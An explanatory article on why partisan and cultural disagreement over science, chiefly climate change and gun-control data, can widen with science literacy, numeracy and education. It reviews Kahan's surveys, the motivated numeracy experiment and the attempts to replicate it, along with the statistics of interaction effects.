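# Polarization that grows with expertise and scientific literacy

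## What it means for disagreement to grow with knowledge

Knowledge-linked polarization occurs when the gap in opinion between two groups is larger among their more knowledgeable members. These are groups that people see as part of who they are, based on political party, religion or a shared view of how society should run. The standard case is climate change in the United States. Liberals and conservatives who do well on a science quiz disagree about it more than those who do badly, a result that Dan Kahan of Yale University and colleagues made well known in 2012. Researchers have looked for the pattern on other issues, in other countries and among professionals, with mixed results, and they disagree about what causes it.

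The finding drew attention because many people expected the opposite. The deficit account is the view that people reject scientific findings because they lack knowledge or reasoning skill, so more of either should bring agreement. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, call the usual name, "deficit model", somewhat pejorative, but describe the view as the default assumption of many policy makers and scientists. The view has some basis. Surveys in the United States and Europe repeatedly found people who did not know that the earth orbits the sun or that electrons are smaller than atoms, and someone who lacks such facts is poorly placed to judge a claim about the carbon cycle.

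Using a 2018 survey of about 149,000 people in 144 countries, Sturgis and colleagues found that people with higher science literacy viewed science more favourably in every country except Morocco. But the relationship was weak. After adjusting for age, income, schooling and similar factors, they estimated that a person one standard deviation higher in literacy (a measure of how widely people spread around the average) was only about 0.16 standard deviations more favourable. Their literacy score also rested on only three questions, one of which asked whether the person had ever heard of a vaccine.

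Approving of science in general is also different from accepting a particular finding. The National Academies' *Science Literacy* (2016), a review by a committee of American scholars, describes a pooled analysis of 193 surveys from 40 countries, which found almost no relationship between general science knowledge and attitudes to genetically modified food, and a slightly negative one for environmental science. The committee concluded that the research does not support the claim that raising science literacy would appreciably raise support for science. Besley and Yeo, in *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think It Is* (2026), warn against taking that conclusion too far. They argue that the surveys show a weak link between textbook knowledge and pro-science attitudes, and that messages about risks and benefits, social norms or trustworthiness can still change what people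 believe.

These figures describe relationships across the whole population, so they don't show whether opposed groups are closer together among people who know more.

### Gap, average effect and interaction

Suppose a survey asks two groups how concerned they are about some risk, on a scale from 0 to 10, and sorts each group into people with low and high science literacy. Equal numbers fall into the four cells. The average answers, all invented, are these:

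| | Low science literacy | High science literacy |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 8 |
| Group B | 5 | 4 |

The gap between the groups is the difference between their averages. Group A averages 7 and group B averages 4.5, so the gap is 2.5 points.

The average effect of knowledge is a separate matter. In group A the more literate are 2 points more concerned than the less literate; in group B they are 1 point less concerned. The mean of +2 and −1 is +0.5. ("Effect" is the customary word, but here it means only a difference between people, with no proof that knowledge caused it.)

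The interaction effect is the difference between the two groups in the effect of knowledge, which here is +2 − (−1) = 3. Comparing the gaps between the groups gives the same answer. The groups are 1 point apart among the less literate and 4 points apart among the more literate, and 4 − 1 = 3. If the same group is more concerned at both levels of literacy, a positive interaction of this kind is knowledge-linked polarization. On a graph with literacy along the bottom, the lines for the two groups move apart as literacy increases, a shape that Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) call a funnel in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*.

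Disagreement can grow with knowledge in more than one way. In the next table, the overall gap is always 2.5 points, and only who differs from whom changes.

| Pattern | Group A, low → high | Group B, low → high | Gap at low literacy | Gap at high literacy | Average effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both move apart | 6 → 8 | 5 → 4 | 1 | 4 | +0.5 | +3 |
| Only A moves | 6 → 9 | 5 → 5 | 1 | 4 | +1.5 | +3 |
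| Both rise, A by more | 5 → 9 | 4 → 5 | 1 | 4 | +2.5 | +3 |
| Both rise equally | 7 → 8 | 4.5 → 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | +1 | 0 |
| The groups converge | 7 → 8 | 3 → 7 | 4 | 1 | +2.5 | −3 |

If the science supports greater concern, the deficit account predicts convergence. The convergence row has the same overall gap and average effect as the row in which both groups rise and A rises by more. But the informed members of the two groups nearly agree in the convergence row, while in the other they are 4 points apart. Reporting only the overall gap and the average effect would miss this difference.

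Surveys have found several of these patterns. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, asked 2,000 Americans about fracking, the extraction of gas and oil by fracturing rock. Higher science literacy went with more worry among people who favour equality and collective provision, and with less worry among people who favour social rank and self-reliance, so the two trends offset each other in the sample as a whole. The National Academies describe a different pattern in a study of nanotechnology. People with strong negative feelings about the technology judged its risks much the same whatever they knew, while among everyone else more knowledge went with less concern. These patterns need different explanations. When a group's views don't vary with knowledge, we need to explain why knowledge makes no difference, but when its informed members are further from the scientific view,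 we need to explain why knowledge goes with rejecting the evidence.

People can also be both more accurate and more divided. *Understanding factual belief polarization* reports that highly educated and politically interested respondents gave more accurate answers about climate change than other people, and were also more polarized. On immigration they were again more accurate, but no more polarized.

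Researchers seldom have two neat levels of literacy, so they estimate interactions with a regression, an equation fitted to everyone's answers at once. For the first table it is

concern = 5 + G − K + 3 × G × K

where G is 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B, and K is 1 for high literacy and 0 for low. The 3 in front of the product is the interaction effect. The −1 in front of K is easy to misread. It is the effect of knowledge inside group B, and the average effect is still +0.5. Drummond and Fischhoff avoid the confusion by first fitting a model with no product in it and then adding one product at a time. Signs need care as well. They scored beliefs so that a higher number meant closer to the scientific evidence, and political identity so that a higher number meant more conservative, which makes a negative interaction the mark of polarization in their results.

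### What the statistics can and cannot show

A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that expresses how closely two measurements rise and fall together. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measurement that goes with variation in the other, so a correlation of 0.15 leaves about 98 percent of the variation unaccounted for. An interaction means that the strength or direction of such a relationship depends on something else, here the group a person belongs to.

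Neither one establishes a cause. As the National Academies point out, knowledge may shape attitudes, attitudes may lead people to read up on a subject, or both may happen. Experiments are of limited help because it is hard to teach people about a disputed subject without also framing it. Most surveys in this field compare different people at one moment, so when researchers write that disagreement "grows" with knowledge, or that a group "moves", they usually mean that the gap is wider among people who know more. This does not show that a chemistry course would move a given liberal or conservative further from the other side, and Drummond and Fischhoff leave that question open.

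A replication repeats a study with new participants and as nearly as possible the same method, to see whether it gives the same result. Interactions need replication more than average effects do, because chance affects their estimates more. If each of the four cells above has 100 people, and their answers have a standard deviation of 2.5 points around the cell's average, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is 0.25 points for the average effect and 0.5 points for the interaction. The survey would need four times as many people to reduce the interaction's standard error to 0.25 points.

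Running many tests also increases the risk of false positives. Drummond and Fischhoff tested 36 interactions, combining two kinds of identity with three measures of education on six issues. Even if none of the interactions were real, about two would be expected to pass the usual threshold of one in twenty by chance. They discussed only results that passed a threshold of one in a hundred.

### Four kinds of knowledge

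"People who know more" is also an imprecise phrase. In this literature, science literacy means knowledge of basic scientific facts and methods. The National Academies would like the term to cover more, including an understanding of how peer review, funding and conflicts of interest work, but the short quizzes in national surveys contain little beyond a few questions about facts and method. These questions sample a wider body of knowledge, since someone who knows that electrons are smaller than atoms probably knows similar facts.

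Numeracy is the ability and disposition to understand and use quantitative information. Researchers measure it with word problems such as "If 1 in 20 people in a town of 4,000 catch an illness, how many is that?" A bookkeeper may be excellent at such problems but remember no biology.

Topic knowledge, meaning knowledge of the particular issue in dispute, can relate to polarization differently than general science literacy does. In the climate data that Drummond and Fischhoff used, political polarization was greater among people with higher science literacy but had no relation to scores on a five-question quiz about the polar regions. The sample was small, with 141 people in the main analysis. The relationship between topic knowledge and agreement with scientists can also vary by issue. *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* reports that respondents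 who knew more about such food were more likely to agree that it is safe, whereas those who knew more about global warming were less likely to agree that humans cause it. If a knowledge quiz treats human-caused warming as a fact, people who reject it lose a point, so the score partly measures the opinion it is supposed to explain.

Professional expertise is training and practice in the field that studies the question. A meteorologist has spent years seeing forecasts fail or come true and has colleagues who notice mistakes, but she also has a career and perhaps a school of thought to protect. Any of these could narrow or widen a political gap, and we can't learn which from a quiz given to the general public. Expertise also doesn't extend far beyond its own field. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many people skilled in machine learning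 had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, the study of the risks that AI systems pose.

Studies often measure knowledge indirectly, by years of schooling or by people's own ratings of how much they know. Self-ratings are the more misleading measure. Drummond and Fischhoff note that earlier studies also found disagreement growing with self-rated knowledge, but that these ratings may have little to do with actual knowledge, and that overconfidence could by itself produce more extreme positions.

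### Four explanations

There are four explanations for the cases in which the gap does widen. More than one can be true, and each can produce a wider gap among the knowledgeable, so finding such a gap does not show which is right. The first is identity-protective cognition, a form of motivated reasoning (assessing evidence in a way that serves some goal other than finding the truth) in which the goal is to keep one's beliefs in line with those of one's group. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) contrast it with the idea that public conflict over risks comes from poor comprehension. It predicts that people with more knowledge and skill will use them to defend their group's position, so the gap will be widest among these people on issues that have come to mark group membership, but not on others. The second explanation is that people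 judge new evidence by what they already believed about the factual question and distrust sources that contradict it. *Reasoning about climate change* treats this as a rival explanation that any test must rule out. It predicts that more reflective people will give their earlier beliefs more weight, and that skill will no longer be associated with partisan bias when researchers compare people who began with the same belief. The third is elite cues, which are signals from party leaders, media or other prominent figures about which position belongs to which side. People may simply adopt the position marked as theirs. Drummond and Fischhoff suggest, speculatively, that better-informed people pick up more of these signals. If so, the gap should be widest among them where leaders have publicly split and absent where they have not. The fourth is rational divergence, in which disagreement persists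 or grows although each side updates correctly on its own evidence and background assumptions. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) give the example of two spectators who agree that white is winning a chess game but name different people as the better player, because they disagree about who has the white pieces. This explanation predicts that people who know more will disagree more while such assumptions differ, and will move closer together once they settle them.

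## Climate change and the American public

Much of the case for identity-protective cognition comes from one survey. In January 2010 a polling firm asked a nationally representative sample of 1,540 American adults about their values, knowledge of science and worries about climate change. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) used the answers to test the deficit account against a cultural one.

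In the strong form of the deficit account, people lack scientific knowledge and also judge risks by quick impressions because careful reasoning is hard. The account can also explain cultural differences if people who can't weigh the evidence copy those around them. But then copying should be most common among people with the least knowledge and skill, and the gap between cultural groups should shrink as knowledge and skill increase.

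### How the survey measured values and knowledge

In this research, a cultural worldview is a person's position on two scales. The hierarchy-egalitarianism scale measures whether a person thinks authority should follow fixed social ranks, such as those of class, race and sex. The individualism-communitarianism scale measures whether a person thinks people should secure their own well-being without interference, or society should secure it for everyone and may limit individual choices to do so. Respondents rated six statements for each scale. Agreeing that the country has "gone too far in pushing equal rights" moved a person towards hierarchy, and agreeing that the government "interferes far too much" in everyday life moved them towards individualism.

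Kahan and colleagues called people in the top half of both scales "hierarchical individualists" and people in the bottom half of both "egalitarian communitarians". They expected hierarchical individualists to doubt environmental dangers because they value commerce and industry, and accepting the dangers would justify restrictions on both. They expected egalitarian communitarians, who blame commerce and industry for inequality, to readily believe that industry is also dangerous.

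The average member of each group was a political moderate who leaned slightly towards one party. Even so, the two worldview scales accounted for 31 percent of the variation in climate concern, compared with 24 percent for party and ideology together. Part of that difference may come from the wording of the scales, because several of their statements are about whether government should limit people's choices, and someone who rejects such limits has an obvious reason to dislike climate policy.

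The science literacy quiz had eight questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and the average respondent got 5.9 right. The numeracy test had 14 problems that varied widely in difficulty. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, which only 12 percent of respondents got right. Many people first think it costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Kahan and colleagues combined the two tests into one score for most of the analysis. They measured concern with a single question: how much risk does climate change pose to human health, safety or prosperity, from 0 (none) to 10 (extreme)?

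### A large gap and a small slope

Egalitarian communitarians rated the risk of climate change at 7.4 on average, and hierarchical individualists at 3.15. Ignorance can't explain this gap of more than four points, because the hierarchical individualists did slightly better on the tests of science literacy and numeracy. Across the whole sample, concern correlated at −0.05 with science literacy and −0.09 with numeracy. The deficit account predicts positive correlations, and these are negative, though tiny. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, the less concerned respondents answered an average of 12.6 of the 22 questions correctly, and the more concerned 12.3.

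Concern rose with test score among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). These correlations are also small, with test scores accounting for about 0.6 percent of the variation in concern in the first group and 1.4 percent in the second.

The regression that Kahan and colleagues published makes it possible to compare the slopes with the gap. With every quantity in standard deviations from its average, it is

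concern = −0.04K − 0.46H − 0.30I − 0.05(H × K) − 0.02(I × K)

where K is the combined test score, H is hierarchy and I is individualism. For a person one standard deviation above average on both worldview scales, H and I are both 1, and concern comes to −0.76 − 0.11K. For a person one standard deviation below average on both, it is 0.76 + 0.03K. The gap between them is therefore 1.52 + 0.14K. The next table turns this into points on the 0 to 10 scale and does the same for a parallel question about nuclear power. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average test score.

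| Estimated concern | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change: egalitarian communitarian | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Climate change: hierarchical individualist | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Climate change: gap (before rounding the rows above) | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Nuclear power: egalitarian communitarian | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Nuclear power: hierarchical individualist | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Nuclear power: gap | 1.5 | 2.6 |

On climate change, people with low scores are already 4.7 points apart, and the gap is about one point wider among people with high scores, so most of the division is already present among people who know little science. The widening is also statistically fragile. If there were no real interaction, chance would still produce a result this strong nearly one time in twenty, and the interaction terms add only about 0.3 percentage points to the share of variation the equation accounts for. Kahan and colleagues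 found a much clearer interaction when they replaced the worldview scales with party and ideology and combined the climate and nuclear questions, which is some reassurance that the pattern is real.

The gap would count against the deficit account even if it stayed the same size instead of widening.

On nuclear power, people with higher test scores were less worried in both groups. The drop was steeper among hierarchical individualists, so the gap between the groups again widened with the score. Kahan and colleagues therefore treat this as the same finding as for climate change. But egalitarian communitarians with high scores were further from their group's typical anti-nuclear view than those with low scores. If people use skill to defend their group's position, we would expect high scorers to be closer to it.

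### Why conforming could serve the individual

Kahan and colleagues explain the climate result by looking at what a belief about climate change does for the person who holds it. An ordinary person's opinion has no effect on the climate, even when the person acts on it as a consumer or voter, because one individual's contribution is too small to matter. Holding a mistaken opinion therefore does the person no harm.

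A person's opinion on climate change can matter a good deal among friends and colleagues. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about global warming might be shunned, and so might an English professor in Boston who tells her department that the scientific consensus is a hoax. People depend on those around them for material and emotional support, so both would probably be better off holding the local view, whatever the evidence.

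Kahan and colleagues draw on older research which found that people unconsciously seek out and credit information that supports the values they define themselves by. They do this to avoid inner conflict and to keep their standing in the group that shares those values. Knowledge and skill make this easier, because they help people find more evidence for the group's position and explain away more of the evidence against it.

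Reasoning that helps each person can then hurt everyone, because a society that reasons this way will be slow to agree on facts it needs for its own safety, however skilled its members are at reasoning. Kahan and colleagues call this a tragedy of the risk-perception commons, after the shared pasture that herders ruin because each gains by adding one more animal. They argue that clearer information won't settle the dispute while one answer signals disloyalty, so they recommend that communicators use messengers from different cultural groups and present policies in ways that don't threaten any group's values.

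The argument is weak where it moves from incentive to belief. A person's standing among peers depends on what they say openly, so the refinery worker could keep quiet and still privately accept the science. Showing that the incentive changes belief requires evidence that people's reasoning shifts towards their group's view without their noticing, and the 2012 survey didn't measure how respondents reasoned. It also measured respondents' own values, not the opinions of their friends or colleagues, so it offers no direct evidence of the social pressure.

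The survey also doesn't show why the gap widens. People with high scores may follow politics more closely or have had longer to settle into a view, and either could widen the gap without motivated reasoning. Kahan and colleagues called their interpretation provisional and said it needed experimental tests. The best known of these tests, on gun control, came a year later. Kahan also wrote on the Cultural Cognition Project's website that the result doesn't mean science literacy or numeracy causes the conflict. He blamed the antagonistic meanings that positions on climate change had acquired.

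### Education, party and political leaders

Sociologists had already found a similar pattern with education but explained it differently. McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, combined ten national Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010. Among Democrats, 59 percent of those without a college degree and 79 percent of those with one believed that the effects of global warming had already begun. Among Republicans, the figures were 40 and 45 percent. The party gap was 19 points among people without a degree and 34 points among graduates, although graduates in both parties were more likely to accept the science.

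The contrast was starker for self-rated understanding. Republicans who thought they understood global warming very well were less likely than other Republicans to say it had begun, by 37 to 44 percent, while Democrats who thought so were much more likely than other Democrats to say it had.

McCright and Dunlap attribute this to elite cues. From the early 1990s, conservative think tanks, parts of the fossil fuel industry and Republican leaders challenged climate science, while Democratic leaders and environmental groups promoted it. More educated people on each side would take in more of what their own side's leaders and media said. The timing fits this explanation better than a change in Americans' basic values or skill with numbers, which are unlikely to have shifted enough in nine years to explain why the party gap on whether warming had begun grew from 11 points in 2001 to 41 in 2010.

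Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, reached a compatible conclusion from Gallup polls taken in 1990, 2000 and 2010. People seemed to divide by party on the issue only as they acquired information and became familiar with elite cues. None of this rules out identity-protective cognition, which also requires someone to make a factual question a marker of group membership.

*Education, politics and opinions about climate change* (Hamilton, 2010) shows that results depend heavily on how knowledge is measured. It used 2008 telephone surveys of 541 people in New Hampshire and 1,008 in rural Michigan, which asked whether global warming would seriously threaten the respondent's way of life. In New Hampshire, 43 percent of Democrats and 41 percent of Republicans who said they understood the issue "not very well" saw a threat. Among those who said they understood it very well, 64 percent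 of Democrats and 14 percent of Republicans did. Few people chose the lower rating, so the figures for that group are rough estimates, but the 50-point gap among those who chose the higher rating is hard to dismiss.

Formal education, however, didn't significantly widen the party gap in New Hampshire. In Michigan, education did but self-rated understanding didn't. Hamilton mentions his earlier analysis of the General Social Survey, which tested science knowledge with a quiz. There, people who knew more science were simply more concerned about the effects of climate change. Self-ratings may produce the widest splits because a Republican who has read a lot of sceptical websites may sincerely report a very good understanding.

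### Knowledge or allegiance

In *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* (2015), Kahan doubted an assumption shared by all these studies, that people's answers to questions about global warming report their beliefs about the world. In a 2014 survey of 2,000 Americans, he found a correlation of 0.65 in size between people's concern about global warming and their position on a left-right scale. The scale combined party and ideology, which had a correlation of 0.64 with each other. Statistically, a question about global warming measured people's political outlook about as well as another question about politics.

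He then compared people by their scores on an 18-question test of science comprehension, which mixed science facts, numeracy and problems like the bat and ball. At the average score, a liberal Democrat had close to an 80 percent chance of saying that humans are causing global warming, and a conservative Republican had under 20 percent. At a score one standard deviation higher, the figures were 90 and 13 percent.

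Kahan wrote a second test, on climate science, to separate knowledge from allegiance. He began most of its questions with the words "Climate scientists believe", an idea he took from surveys on evolution, where a similar opening changes how religious people answer. He also balanced the questions, so that a person who was simply worried about the climate would tend to be right that scientists expect coastal flooding but wrong that they expect more skin cancer, while a person who dismissed every danger would make the opposite mistakes.

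With this wording, most of the political divide disappeared. Left-leaning and right-leaning respondents did about equally well, and people who believed in human-caused warming scored no better than those who rejected it. Most Americans, including conservative Republicans, knew that scientists blame carbon dioxide, but few people of any party knew much beyond that. Among respondents with average scores, about 80 percent of liberal Democrats and 70 percent of conservative Republicans thought that scientists expect global warming to cause skin cancer. Most respondents seem to have assumed that scientists predict whatever sounds bad. Those with the highest scores resisted that assumption and knew best what scientists think, but they were also the most divided over whether humans are warming the planet.

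Kahan concludes that people reason both to find out what science knows and to be members in good standing of their community, and that the usual survey question measures only the second use. He calls identity-protective reasoning perfectly rational for the individual but collectively disastrous.

A conservative who correctly reports what climate scientists believe, and then gives a different opinion of her own, may think the scientists are wrong or don't deserve her trust. Kahan considers this alternative explanation and replies that in most surveys people on both sides think scientists agree with them, so few can be knowingly rejecting the consensus. But he suspects that people also answer questions about scientific consensus out of loyalty, which weakens his reply. His test makes it hard to blame the divide on Republicans not having heard what scientists say, but it doesn't show whether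 those who have heard it are showing loyalty or distrust.

### Education and the party gap in 2026

The party gap has kept growing since these studies. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports that in a March 2026 poll, 90 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans attributed rising temperatures to human activities. In 2001 the figures were 72 and 52 percent. The parties are somewhat closer on whether the planet is warming at all. The National Survey on Energy and the Environment (2025) found that 94 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans saw solid evidence of warming.

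The best recent figures on education come from a Pew Research Center survey of 3,524 adults in March 2026. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) breaks down the answers by party and education. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

| Percent choosing each answer | High school or less | Some college | College graduate | Postgraduate degree |
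|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats: warming is mostly human-caused | 63 | 72 | 86 | 90 |
| Republicans: warming is mostly human-caused | 20 | 20 | 22 | 20 |
| Party gap, in points | 43 | 52 | 64 | 70 |
| Republicans: mostly natural patterns | 29 | 39 | 42 | 48 |
| Republicans: no solid evidence of warming | 25 | 22 | 21 | 22 |
| Democrats: not sure | 22 | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| Republicans: not sure | 26 | 18 | 15 | 10 |

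So the gap is still much wider among the educated. Education is associated with different answers in both parties, although the first two rows suggest this only for Democrats. Educated Republicans are less often unsure and more often say that the warming is natural. In both parties, more educated people are more likely to have an opinion, and it is usually the one associated with their party.

This also accounts for some of the widening. If we leave out everyone who was not sure, the gap grows from about 54 points among those with a high school education or less to about 71 among those with a postgraduate degree, an increase of 17 points compared with 27 in the full table. Elite cues and identity-protective cognition could both produce this pattern, and years of schooling are a poor proxy for reasoning skill.

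Age divides Republicans far more than education does. In the same survey, 39 percent of Republicans under 30 said warming is mostly human-caused, compared with 8 percent of those 65 and over.

Brown and Hamilton (2021) note that studies have replicated the interaction between education and politics for several environmental opinions. Bentley and Horne (2025) are more hopeful about education. In *Learning is believing*, they argue that education raises concern and that politics mostly reflects it. They compared 3,048 American counties and found that, within each state, counties with more college graduates were more concerned about climate change. The relationship was stronger in colder states, where Bentley and Horne think people notice warming more, and weaker in many conservative southern states. It held after they accounted for how each county voted in 2020.

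Their data describe counties, though, and a county average can hide the partisan split. In the Pew survey, the share of all adults who blame human activity rises from 40 percent among the least educated to 62 percent among those with postgraduate degrees, even though the share among Republicans stays flat. A county with more graduates could therefore be more concerned on average even if education had persuaded no Republicans.

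Bentley and Horne also use a flawed measure of how noticeable warming is. They divide each state's recent temperature rise by its average temperature in degrees Celsius, a scale whose zero point is arbitrary. One degree of warming therefore counts four times as much in a state that averages 5°C as in one that averages 20°C. In Fahrenheit, the ratio would be about 1.7.

Their suggestion about politics deserves more attention than the index does. They think people choose the party that matches their views, whereas most of this literature assumes that the party or the group comes first. If some well-educated Republicans became convinced that humans are warming the planet and left the party partly for that reason, the educated Republicans who remained would look as if their schooling had made no difference. The partisan gap among graduates would widen even though nobody had reasoned in defence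 of a group. Polls that question different people each year can't rule this out. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to see whether their party or their opinion changed first.

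## The skin cream and gun control experiment

The climate surveys recorded what people believed, but not how they reached those beliefs. In the spring of 2013, Kahan and colleagues tested whether people use skill with numbers to defend their group's position. They gave 1,111 American adults a problem with a known answer and varied whether that answer suited each person's politics. Their paper, *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, became the best-known experimental evidence for identity-protective cognition, but most independent attempts to repeat its main result have failed.

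### A table that misleads at a glance

Participants read about an invented study of a new cream for skin rashes, in which one group of patients used the cream and another did not. Participants saw the four counts in the first two columns below, but not the totals or percentages.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Total | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 298 | 74.8% |
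| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 | 128 | 83.6% |

They then had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who didn't.

Most people take one of two shortcuts. Some compare the numbers in the top row, where 223 users got better and only 75 got worse, and conclude that the cream works. They ignore the patients without the cream, most of whom also got better. Others compare the numbers in the first column, where 223 users got better but only 107 non-users did. They ignore that more than twice as many people used the cream as went without it. The correct method is to compare proportions. About 75 percent of users got better, against 84 percent of non-users, so the users did worse. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

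A second version of the problem had the same numbers with the column headings swapped. In that version, 25 percent of users got better, compared with 16 percent of non-users, but both shortcuts suggest that the cream does harm.

The other two versions used the same four numbers for a political question. The rows separated cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns from cities that had not, and the columns showed how many had crime go up or down over the next year. In one version, crime was more likely to fall in cities with a ban, which suits liberals, and in the other it was more likely to rise in those cities, which suits conservatives. Each participant saw only one of the four tables, chosen at random.

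### The result for the most numerate

Participants also reported their party and ideology and took a nine-question numeracy test, on which the average score was 3.7. The table was hard enough that 59 percent of people across all versions gave the wrong answer, which is worse than random guessing.

People with higher numeracy did better on the skin cream problem, while politics made no meaningful difference. Even in the top half of numeracy scores, only 48 percent of people answered correctly, compared with 75 percent of those who got seven or more questions right on the numeracy test, roughly the top tenth. When the same numbers described gun control, only 57 percent of these top scorers answered correctly.

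Participants' success in reading the gun control table depended on which answer was correct. Kahan and colleagues estimated how much more likely a person with seven correct answers on the numeracy test was to read the table correctly than a person with three. The results are in percentage points, with 95 percent margins of error in brackets.

| What the gun table supported | Gain for conservative Republicans | Gain for liberal Democrats |
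|---|---|---|
| Crime more likely to rise with a ban | 21 (±16) | 11 (±20) |
| Crime more likely to fall with a ban | 3 (±16) | 32 (±20) |

Numeracy helped people much more when the correct answer suited their side. Partisans whose side the data supported were right more often than partisans whose side the data contradicted, and the gap was wider among people with high numeracy (45 percentage points) than among people with low numeracy (25 points). The deficit account predicts that the gap would be narrower among people with high numeracy.

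The 20-point widening of the gap is an imprecise estimate, though, with a margin of error of 16 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36. Most of the widening also came from the version in which crime fell, where numeracy widened the gap by 29 points (32 minus 3), compared with only 10 where crime rose. And if about a tenth of the sample scored seven or more, fewer than 30 such people read each table, counting both parties.

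To explain this result, Kahan and colleagues argue that high numeracy helps mainly when the first impression is unwelcome, because that is when people use it. Suppose a liberal sees the table in which crime fell after a ban. Either shortcut gives her the unwelcome impression that bans increase crime, so she looks again and, if she is numerate, works out the proportions and gets the right answer. If she sees the other table, she gets the welcome impression that bans work, so she stops there and gets the wrong answer. For conservatives, the pattern is reversed.

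The researchers also considered whether partisans had given their side's answer without studying the numbers. If so, less numerate partisans would have done as well as more numerate ones when the correct answer suited their side, but they did much worse.

### Attempts to repeat the result

One early dispute was over a very small study, *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017). The study found that people read political tables with a bias, but did not find that numerate people were more biased than others. Ballarini and Sloman called this a failure to replicate, and Kahan objected. In an email that appears in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), he told them that their sample differed from his in size and in how much people varied in numeracy and ideology.

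In a guest post on the Cultural Cognition Project's website, Mark Brandt noted that Ballarini and Sloman had tested 66 students, 1 percent of them conservative, and had given each student several problems instead of one. A sample with almost no conservatives can't show whether numerate conservatives reason differently from other conservatives.

In a 2017 reply, *Rumors of the "Nonreplication" of the "Motivated Numeracy Effect" are greatly exaggerated*, Kahan and Peters argued that a proper test needs a large sample that matches the spread of numeracy and politics among ordinary Americans, and that the failures may come from small samples of people who were easy to recruit. They also reported successfully repeating the experiment with 1,596 people.

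Larger studies by other teams followed:

| Test | Participants | Political topic | Was the bias larger among the numerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse and Grant (2020) | 504 Australians | Climate change | Yes |
| Connor and colleagues (2020) | 746 Europeans, mostly British | Immigration | No |
| Persson and colleagues (2021) | 3,000 people | Gun control | Not in general |
| Maguire and colleagues (2022) | 1,500 Americans | COVID-19 | No |
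| Stagnaro and colleagues (2023) | 2,355 Americans | Five topics | No |
| Yu and Opfer (2024) | 1,000 Americans | Gun control | No |

These tests are not equally informative. In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) planned for 1,600 participants but had 746, whom they divided among eight versions. An interaction is hard to detect in a sample of that size, so their failure to find one is weak evidence against it. They also asked participants to research the topic for about ten minutes before seeing the table, which could have changed how people read it.

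*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) is harder to dismiss, because it had nearly three times as many participants as the original study and the researchers set out their analysis in advance. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, report that Persson and colleagues found no general interaction between ideology and numeracy. Yu and Opfer also found none in their own study of participants from an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

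The effect may depend on the topic. Yu and Opfer describe earlier research in which more numerate people were less biased about refugees and crime, but more biased about gender quotas and company profits. If the effect exists only on some topics, finding out which ones would take many studies, and a few positive results among many tests could also be due to chance.

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) count one successful replication by an independent team (Nurse and Grant), six failures and three mixed results. One study they count as a failure is *Interpreting politically charged numerical information* (Baker, Patel and colleagues, 2020), which examined how numeracy and problem difficulty affect accuracy. Connor and colleagues give a more favorable count of the earlier research, with four successes, including Kahan and Peters's own.

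Part of the difference comes from how researchers use the term "motivated numeracy". Connor and colleagues write that they reproduced the motivated numeracy effect even though they found no greater polarization among numerate people. They apparently mean that people read a table better when it suits their politics. Stagnaro and colleagues mean that this bias grows with numeracy, the only part of the result that separates Kahan's account from the deficit account. When someone reports that motivated numeracy replicated, it helps to check which of these they found.

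### The 2023 test

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to answer the complaint about samples. They used AmeriSpeak, a panel that the research organisation NORC recruits by randomly sampling the US population instead of taking volunteers. Beforehand, they asked one of the original researchers whether this panel was representative enough to meet the criticism, and the researcher said it was. Their sample was about twice the size of the original, and they published their plan before running the study.

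In January 2022, each of the 2,355 participants received one of five topics at random: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. They gave their position on the topic, took a nine-question numeracy test and then read a table with the original four numbers.

People showed a political bias, as they were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their political identity (95 percent interval 5.2 to 13.5 points). But numeracy helped almost equally whether or not the answer suited them. The same increase in numeracy went with an 11.1-point higher chance of a correct answer when that answer was congenial and an 11.0-point higher chance when it was not. The interaction was 0.002, or a fifth of a percentage point, with a p-value of 0.94. If numeracy made no difference to the bias, chance alone would produce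 an interaction at least this large 94 percent of the time.

The original researchers had found that numeracy mattered mainly near the top of the scale, so a straight-line analysis might have missed the effect. Stagnaro and colleagues also fitted a curve and got essentially the same result. They found no interaction when they analyzed liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans separately.

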